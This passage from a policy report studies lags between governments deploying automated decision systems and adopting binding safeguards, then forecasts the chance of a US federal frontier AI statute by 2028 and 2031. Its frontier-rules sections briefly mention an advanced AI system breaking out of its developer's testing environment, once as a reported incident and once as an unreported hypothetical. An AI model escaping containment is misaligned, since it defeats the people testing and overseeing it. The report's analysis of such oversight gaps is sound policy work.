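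Expected savings do not always delay safeguards. Germany's tax offices stood to save a great deal of staff time by automating assessments, yet the safeguards came before the automation. The offices needed a statute to automate, so the expected savings gave them a reason to seek one. Savings probably delay rules mainly where an agency can automate without a statute.

### What legislators do not know

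People outside an agency can't propose a rule for a system they don't know about. The Markup reviewed nearly 40 state bills, introduced over about four years, to study or regulate government agencies' automated decisions. Only Vermont's had passed, and it created a task force whose recommendations the state had so far ignored. Legislators and advocacy groups behind bills in California, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York and Washington did not have a clear idea of how widely their state agencies used such systems.

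Some legislatures passed up a chance to learn which systems their governments used. Washington legislators had kept asking which systems the state used, but a study group set up after a bill failed in 2020 rejected a proposal to survey state agencies. New York City did survey its agencies and listed 16 systems in nine of them, but members of the city's task force suspected that the true number was much higher.

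A 2023 California law went further by requiring an annual inventory of "high-risk" systems. The first inventory listed none. The second, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six in use. The department had started interviewing agencies that reported a system, but each agency still decided what counted, and six agencies withdrew systems they had first reported. The department also interprets the law's categories as excluding tax systems.

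One of the six systems scores prisoners from 1 to 5 on their risk of reoffending. A score of 5 bars them from certain programmes that prepare people for release. The prison department cannot change an automated score, so prisoners who think theirs is wrong must appeal to the county that supplied their criminal record. Johnson pointed out in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that another of the systems, COMPAS, had been in use for at least a decade. The official number of such systems was still zero when the Senate committee stopped Bill 1248, four weeks before the new inventory came out.

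Two researchers asked for the data behind the first inventory and received a spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency. In CalMatters' *California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), they object that nobody verifies the answers and that agencies face no penalty for wrong ones. They also argue that transparency laws entrench automation by accepting that agencies will use it. That second argument goes too far, because legislators can hardly ban a system they don't know about.

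Secrecy cannot explain all the long lags. Of the four systems with the longest lags among the 19 cases, two may have run for years before the public could know about them: France's benefits score and the FBI's face searches. The other two, British police cameras and American airport face matching, were public from their first year and still have no binding safeguard.

Washington also complicates the explanation. Its legislature passed a facial recognition law in the same year that its general bill on automated decisions failed. Seattle's use of facial recognition had been public since 2014, and that public knowledge may have helped the law pass. But facial recognition is also much easier to define than automated decisions. Opponents of the general bill told legislators that it would cover red-light cameras and most of the state crime laboratory's work. Engstrom likewise expects tailored laws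 to be most feasible for well-defined technologies such as facial recognition.

### Why some American states act first

Statistical studies of American states cover AI laws in general, most of which have little to do with government's own software. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) uses an event-history model to estimate how different conditions change a state's chance of adopting its first AI law in a given year. The paper counts 181 bills between 2018 and 2022, of which states enacted 27.

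States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high. The researchers suggest that when the economy is poor, legislators avoid a technology that voters associate with job losses. Larger state economies and Democratic control of the whole state government were weakly associated with adoption. The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and adoption by a neighbouring state had no significant effect.

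The inflation result does little to explain why one state acts before another, because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. The unemployment result could instead reflect shortened legislative sessions, since unemployment jumped in 2020, when the pandemic cut many sessions short.

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, examined 385 bills using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome instead of estimating the effect of each one. States introduced many bills if they leaned Democratic and had young populations, or if they were rich and had Democratic governors. Older, poorer and Republican-leaning states introduced few. The researchers infer that some states lack the money and staff to legislate, and others lack the political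 will.

The study measures bills introduced, not laws enacted. Of the two American states with completed lags, Washington fits the study's findings better than Michigan. Washington is in the active group. Michigan is among the states with few bills, yet it adopted its human-review law under a Republican governor, well before Washington regulated facial recognition. Vermont is also in the inactive group, although it was the first state to set up a study group on automated decisions.

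Success rates are more informative about government systems. States enacted about 15 per cent of the AI bills that Parinandi and colleagues counted. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* gives a similar rate of 16 per cent for 2020–2025 (175 of 1,116 bills). The Markup listed nearly 40 bills on agencies' own decisions, of which one passed. The lists overlap and The Markup's is small, but we would expect this gap if governments find it harder to regulate themselves.

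### The case that existing law is enough

A long lag might be harmless if general law already protected people. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) examines five legal concerns about automated government in the United States: accountability, due process, transparency, privacy and equality. It concludes that none is an insurmountable barrier for agencies that automate responsibly.

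On accountability, Coglianese and Lai argue that algorithms can satisfy the American constitutional rule that Congress may delegate power only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. The Supreme Court has accepted principles as vague as the "public interest", whereas a learning algorithm cannot work until someone has stated its goal with mathematical precision. They also compare software with the officials it replaces, noting that judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race and that disability decisions differ markedly from one official to another. An agency may find it easier to correct one shared program than to retrain hundreds of staff.

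That last advantage depends on the agency admitting the error. Robodebt's averaging rule was simple to switch off, but the government took four years to do it. Coglianese and Lai also mainly ask whether an agency may lawfully automate, not whether a person wronged by the software can find out and get a remedy.

Engstrom, who also prefers adapting existing law to writing new law, concedes that existing law has gaps. American courts generally do not review an agency's choice of whom to investigate, and he describes this as a deliberate feature of the law. Many of the systems in the 19 cases make that choice, so a score like France's would be hard to challenge on ordinary administrative grounds in an American court. But Engstrom warns that more procedure could paralyse agencies that are already too cautious, and that wealthy interests exploit procedural rules more readily than poor claimants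 do.

The cases partly support his side. Litigation under general law ended Robodebt, SyRI and Britain's visa tool after 3.9, 5.4 and 4.6 years, about as long as tailored safeguards took in the cases where governments adopted any. However, the Open Rights Group argues that a ruling against one system cannot deal with systemic problems.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, gives the fullest official reply. Published on 14 September after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, it found the law "patchy and confused". Many regulators cover some harms, but no single body coordinates them, so some people harmed by AI will get no redress. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its findings are not specific to public agencies, because the inquiry also covered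 businesses, but two of its examples, profiling prisoners and scanning faces in public, are state activities.

### Waiting to learn

Lawmakers might also wait to see how a technology works before they regulate it. A hasty rule can do harm, and Virginia replaced its ban on police facial recognition after a year. A lobbyist for Maryland's technology industry told legislators that methods for measuring bias were still too immature to put in law.

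Legislatures do not seem to delay in order to learn, since they collect little evidence while they wait. Canada comes closest to learning as it goes, having revised its directive several times. Washington's study group declined to ask agencies which systems they used, and New York City's task force spent two years without agreeing on a definition of an automated decision system.

Governments have also begun to loosen rules before they could learn from them. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) compared policy documents from the United States, the European Union and China between 2020 and early 2025. The three started from different worries: falling behind in innovation, losing public trust and social instability. After 2024, all three moved towards softer regulation that put innovation ahead of precaution. The study chose documents for their prominence, so it is better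 evidence of governments' priorities than of changes in binding law.

Later events in the United States and Europe fit the pattern. Denford and colleagues note that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers obstructive. In 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI days before the first were due to apply, so the delay cannot have been a response to how they worked in practice. Britain's plans for a police facial recognition law are evidence against the pattern, though the law would also help the police use the technology more widely.

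## What do these lags imply for forecasts of frontier AI rules?

If a US federal law on frontier models were as likely in any year as a binding safeguard was for the 19 government systems, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of one being in force by December 2028 and a 20 per cent chance by December 2031. China, the EU and California have bound frontier developers faster than that rate suggests, and allowing for this raises the estimates to roughly 20 per cent by 2028 and 45 per cent by 2031.

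### Do government systems belong in the reference class?

Reference-class forecasting goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who noticed that people planning a project think about its details and ignore how long similar projects took. They proposed starting from the base rate and only then adjusting for whatever is unusual about the case. The forecast usually depends more on which cases are chosen than on the arithmetic.

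Whether the 19 systems are a good guide to delays in frontier AI rules depends on why their safeguards were late. If the cause was a slow legislature, frontier AI rules should be delayed too, because the Congress that never passed a law on the FBI's face searches would also have to pass a law on frontier models. If the cause was secrecy or an agency's reluctance to bind itself, frontier AI rules should face much less of that delay, because products such as ChatGPT are publicly known and the government would be regulating companies such as OpenAI rather than itself.

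As with government AI, the timing of frontier AI rules seems to depend partly on whether deployment requires legal permission. Germany legislated early because its tax offices could not use fully automated assessments without a statute. Outside China, a company needs no government's permission to release a model, so nothing forces a legislature to act before launch.

The pooled rate also describes how quickly one system in one agency gets a rule, whereas a frontier law covers a whole industry in one jurisdiction. The government cases are therefore a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but they are not enough on their own.

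Regulating private companies should be easier for a government than regulating itself, because the department that drafts the law doesn't lose its own savings from AI or have to pay for extra reviewers. But companies know far more about their models than regulators do, and they can challenge a rule in court, which a benefits office rarely does.

Lobbying has the opposite effect. Government agencies lobby too, as California's courts did, but they do not finance election campaigns. Several prominent AI companies have formed super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections, according to the technology site Built In. Much of the fight has been over state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Senior Republicans then tried to use a defence bill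 to override state rules with federal law. An article posted by Representative Lieu's office reports that this attempt won no support from Democrats and drew criticism from prominent Republicans.

Lobbying may slow a federal law less than this suggests, because a company that faces separate rules in several states has a reason to want a single set of national rules. The American aviation industry asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because it expected safety standards to help the business grow.

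International competition probably lengthens the wait for binding rules in the United States. Frontier developers compete with foreign rivals in a way that welfare offices do not, so opponents of regulation can argue that rules would let China take the lead. In Europe, the same rivalry may have sped up legislation, because going first gave the EU a chance to set the terms for others.

Public attention is the largest difference. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters in the November midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. No benefits algorithm has drawn comparable attention. However, the poll question combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have been concerned about electricity bills rather than AI.

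Frontier rules also have more existing law to build on. Legislators in Washington can now copy from three states, while Michigan legislators had few examples to follow when they drafted their human-review rule.

### How long have laws taken to follow new capabilities?

An informal analysis published online in 2026 tried to measure this directly. It examined six AI capability milestones from 2017 onwards, in language models, self-driving vehicles and protein structure prediction, across the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and China. For each milestone in each jurisdiction, the analyst looked for the first official document that recognised the capability and the first binding rule that covered it, up to the end of 2025.

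The EU's response to ChatGPT illustrates the method. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so the recognition lag is minus 19 months. Duties for general-purpose models began to apply 51 months after the proposal, for a total lag of 32 months from launch to binding rule. The negative recognition lag makes the EU look quicker to recognize the problem than it was, because the 2021 proposal contained nothing on general-purpose models. Legislators added that chapter after ChatGPT had become popular.

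China was fastest on every milestone for which it had adopted binding rules. The same set of Chinese rules came 8.5 months after the launch of ChatGPT and 5.0 months after that of GPT-4. For self-driving vehicles, China took about 9.5 months and the United States two years. No jurisdiction had adopted a binding rule aimed at protein-prediction models by the end of 2025.

The summary figures are less reliable than the individual dates. The analyst gives China's median lag as 10.2 months in one place and 31 months in another, without reconciling the two. The second figure comes from a version that combines the milestones, perhaps to avoid counting one law several times. The EU's median is between 32 and 62 months in the first version and at least 62 in the second. China's median is therefore shorter than the EU's in both versions, but the two estimates of it differ by about a factor of three.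 Britain and the United States have no median because most of their waits had not ended, a problem that also affects the government cases.

The analyst also counted the days from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 to each government's first substantial response: about 120 in Italy, 258 in China, 334 in the United States and 373 in the EU. Each figure measures something different, so they are not a ranking.

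- Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT under the GDPR. That was an order to one company under general law, and the authority lifted it within weeks, after OpenAI made changes.
- China's date is when its measures on generative AI services took effect, so it corresponds to T4.
- The American date is President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It mostly bound agencies, though it also used a 1950 defence production law to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
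- The EU's date is the political agreement on the AI Act. The duties themselves applied 976 days after ChatGPT's launch.

By the definition of a binding safeguard used for government systems, only China's 258 days would count as a completed lag.

### Frontier rules by December 2026

The lags in the table start at ChatGPT's launch, but the American laws mainly concern models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and the first of those probably appeared only in early 2025.

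| Jurisdiction | First binding rule | Adopted | In force | Years after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Measures on generative AI services | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 0.7 |
| European Union | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2.7 |
| California | Senate Bill 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3.1 |
| New York | RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 4.1, if it starts on time |
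| United States (federal) | None | None | None | At least 4.0 |
| United Kingdom | None | None | None | At least 4.0 |

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later, on 2 August 2026. Under another legacy clause, models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

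The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the reporting duty depends on how the Act defines a serious incident. The Act defines it by its consequences, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer might therefore never have to report a model that broke out of its test environment without hurting anybody.

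California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It took effect 94 days after the governor signed it.

New York's law started out tougher. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed amendments with the legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that these cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat ones, and delayed enforcement to January 2027. A new office in the state's financial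 regulator will write detailed rules, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will also have to report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). Unlike the other two, Illinois requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices every year, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*.

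Congress has passed few of its many AI bills into law. In May 2026, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, showed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 against non-consensual intimate images. A bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue passed the Senate in January 2026, and the tracker still listed it at that stage in August.

The most developed federal proposal on frontier models is the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It took most of its frontier provisions from the states and added audits of large developers every six months by licensed private auditors. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development.

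In July they introduced the frontier part separately as the FRONTIER Act, which would still create one national standard. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Representative Trahan's office). Another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a bill that could pass "this Congress", which ends in early January 2027, when every unfinished bill lapses.

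The Senate has moved more slowly. In September senators were considering a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). By the end of the month the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

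Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and both AI and the Senate's speed became issues in the contest to lead it. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked the candidates for a plan ready on the first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, replied with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). However, Senate leaders have shown enthusiasm before. Schumer launched an effort on AI legislation in 2023, with many of its meetings behind closed doors, but it produced no general AI law.

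Britain promised in July 2024 to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. No such law exists, and Parliament's human rights committee was still calling for an AI bill in September 2026.

### A worked forecast

A forecast needs a question that two people would resolve in the same way. This one will do:

*On 6 December 2028, will a US federal statute be in force that requires developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take specified safety measures, enforceable by a federal agency or court?*

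Executive orders, state laws and voluntary testing do not count. At least one safety duty must already apply, which matches the end point of the headline lag. The five-year version uses 2031 instead of 2028.

If the chance of an event stays the same from year to year, the probability that it happens within a given time is

P = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

The chance of at least one such event is 1 − e^(−rate × years). At the pooled rate from the government cases, 4.4 per cent a year, that chance is 8 per cent over two years and 20 per cent over five. Leaving out Germany's tax assessments lowers the rate to 3.5 per cent a year and the chances to 7 and 16 per cent.

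The answers depend on how the question is worded. If it asked only whether the president had signed a law, the matching rate would be the 6.4 per cent from the count that used adoption dates, and the answers would be 12 and 27 per cent.

A second possible starting point is the record since ChatGPT's launch. China, the EU, Britain and the United States have waited a combined 11.4 years or so for binding frontier rules, and two of the four have adopted them. That implies an adoption rate of 17.5 per cent a year, or a 30 per cent chance of adoption within two years and 58 per cent within five. With only two adoptions, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 63 per cent a year. The estimate also depends heavily on which governments are counted. Three of the 50 American states have adopted frontier laws in some 198 state-years, a rate of only 1.5 per cent a year, although few states have a frontier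 developer to regulate.

The differences between government systems and frontier models can be turned into multipliers on the pooled rate. The sizes below are judgements.

| Difference | Multiplier | Yearly rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | None | 4.4% |
| The law binds companies and not the government | × 1.5 | 6.6% |
| Public attention is much higher | × 2 | 13.2% |
| State laws provide a text to copy | × 1.5 | 19.8% |
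| Developers lobby, though some want one national rule | × 0.8 | 15.8% |
| Fear of falling behind China | × 0.8 | 12.7% |
| The president opposes regulation, until January 2029 | × 0.7 | 8.9% |

The multiplier for attention is about half the apparent effect of scandals on government systems, because that effect depended on Michigan alone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump in September as opposed to regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need Republican votes even to end a filibuster, which takes 60. A much smaller multiplier would be defensible, but this one reflects the fact that a bill overriding state laws would give the White House something it wants.

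The adjusted rates imply a probability of 16 per cent by December 2028 and 42 per cent by December 2031, without the president's multiplier from January 2029 onward. Giving the frontier-only rate a quarter of the weight raises these to about 20 and 45 per cent.

These numbers are uncertain. Without the multiplier for attention, the adjusted figures fall to 8 and 24 per cent, so the forecast depends heavily on whether voters' interest lasts. Multiplying also assumes that the differences are independent, but attention to AI is part of why the states legislated. A constant rate also ignores political timing. If Birkland's two-year window applies to the incident Houchin cited in July 2026, it closes in the middle of 2028, just as the presidential campaign starts to dominate politics. A law signed late that year with a one-year transition would miss the first deadline.

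| Starting point | Yearly rate | By December 2028 | By December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government systems, low end of range | 1.4% | 3% | 7% |
| Government systems, pooled rate | 4.4% | 8% | 20% |
| Government systems, high end of range | 10.2% | 18% | 40% |
| Pooled rate, adjusted | 8.9%, then 12.7% | 16% | 42% |
| China, EU, UK and US since ChatGPT | 17.5% | 30% | 58% |
| Final forecast | Not applicable | About 20% | About 45% |

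A federal statute would not necessarily strengthen protection. The June draft would probably have displaced much of what California, New York and Illinois require, and could have made audit requirements stricter but incident reporting slower. Forecasting the safeguards themselves therefore requires a separate question about what the statute would contain.

### How this compares with published forecasts

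Published predictions on this subject tend to be verbal rather than numerical. In September 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the chance of AI safety legislation before the November election "may be remote". That prediction was right. The pooled rate would have given a probability of about half a per cent for those seven weeks, and the adjusted rate about one per cent. Both are consistent with the prediction, though it was easy to get right.

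Chatham House, a British think tank, predicted in 2026 that AI regulation would diverge further through 2027, with a widening gap between the EU and the United States. This report's forecast for US federal rules is consistent with that. But the EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, and American states have been adding laws, so the gap may narrow a little.

Politicians are more optimistic. After the midterms, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Taken literally, that implies a chance well above 20 per cent by the end of 2028. The gap comes mostly from disagreement about the president and the filibuster, since a Democratic majority can bring a bill to a vote but cannot enact one alone.

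### Lags measured in model generations

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months apart. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply five days before GPT-5 came out, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch. So the fastest large democratic legislature needed about one model generation. If rules for frontier models took as long as the pooled rate implies for government systems, a median of about 16 years, they would arrive six or seven generations late at the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Smaller releases come much faster, and OpenAI had updated GPT-5 twice by the end of 2025.

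This pacing problem fits frontier AI far better than it fits tax software. Leicht writes in *A Moving Target* that the drafters of the AI Act kept designing rules around the technical paradigm of the day, which then changed. He says the same of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its thresholds were based on the computing power used in training, and a year later it would have been hard to identify the leading models with them.

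How much a lag matters depends on what the rule covers. A threshold for a type of model can be out of date before it takes effect. A requirement that companies report accidents or publish how they manage risk goes out of date more slowly because it does not depend on how the next model works. Recent laws have moved toward rules based on the company rather than the model. New York replaced its computing-power test for large developers with the one California uses, annual revenue of more than $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act ties coverage to spending on research and development. However, a small company could train a dangerous model and fall below these thresholds.

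Legislators have also started to plan for revision. Under the June draft, a federal office would have recommended changes to key definitions every year from 2028. Annual updates would still be slower than model releases, but much faster than the EU's three years of negotiation.

### When agencies use frontier models themselves

Government systems now include frontier models. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, said that more than three quarters of the largest federal agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini in 2025, FedScoop reported. There are 24 of these agencies, so at least 190,000 employees received one. Some offices already use AI for politically sensitive work. The Administration for Children and Families uses it to look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders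 against diversity programmes.

A federal frontier law would do little for people whose cases officials handle with AI. It would address catastrophes, such as an incident that injures 50 people, not a caseworker's reliance on a chatbot's wrong summary of a benefits file. The White House memo on agencies' use of AI comes closer to addressing this problem, but it gives the public no rights, and an agency can argue that a summary was not the principal basis for its decision. That argument should worry people, because 9 per cent of the AI summaries of asylum interviews in the Home Office's trial had to be removed.

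Some limits on government AI now come from suppliers' contracts instead of law. In 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk. On 26 March a federal judge, Rita Lin, granted the company a preliminary injunction. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the central questions in the dispute included whether language models should be used in lethal autonomous weapons and what a clause permitting "any lawful use" allows. A contract can restrain an agency from the first day of deployment. Outside Germany, no statute among the 19 cases did this. But the agency can look for a supplier with looser terms, and the public is not a party to the contract.

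For chatbots in government offices, the pooled rate applies without the multipliers above, because the government is again the operator, its staff already depend on the software, and most of the people affected will not know it was used. At 3.5 per cent a year, the chance that a binding safeguard covers a given agency's chatbot is about 7 per cent within two years and 16 per cent within five.
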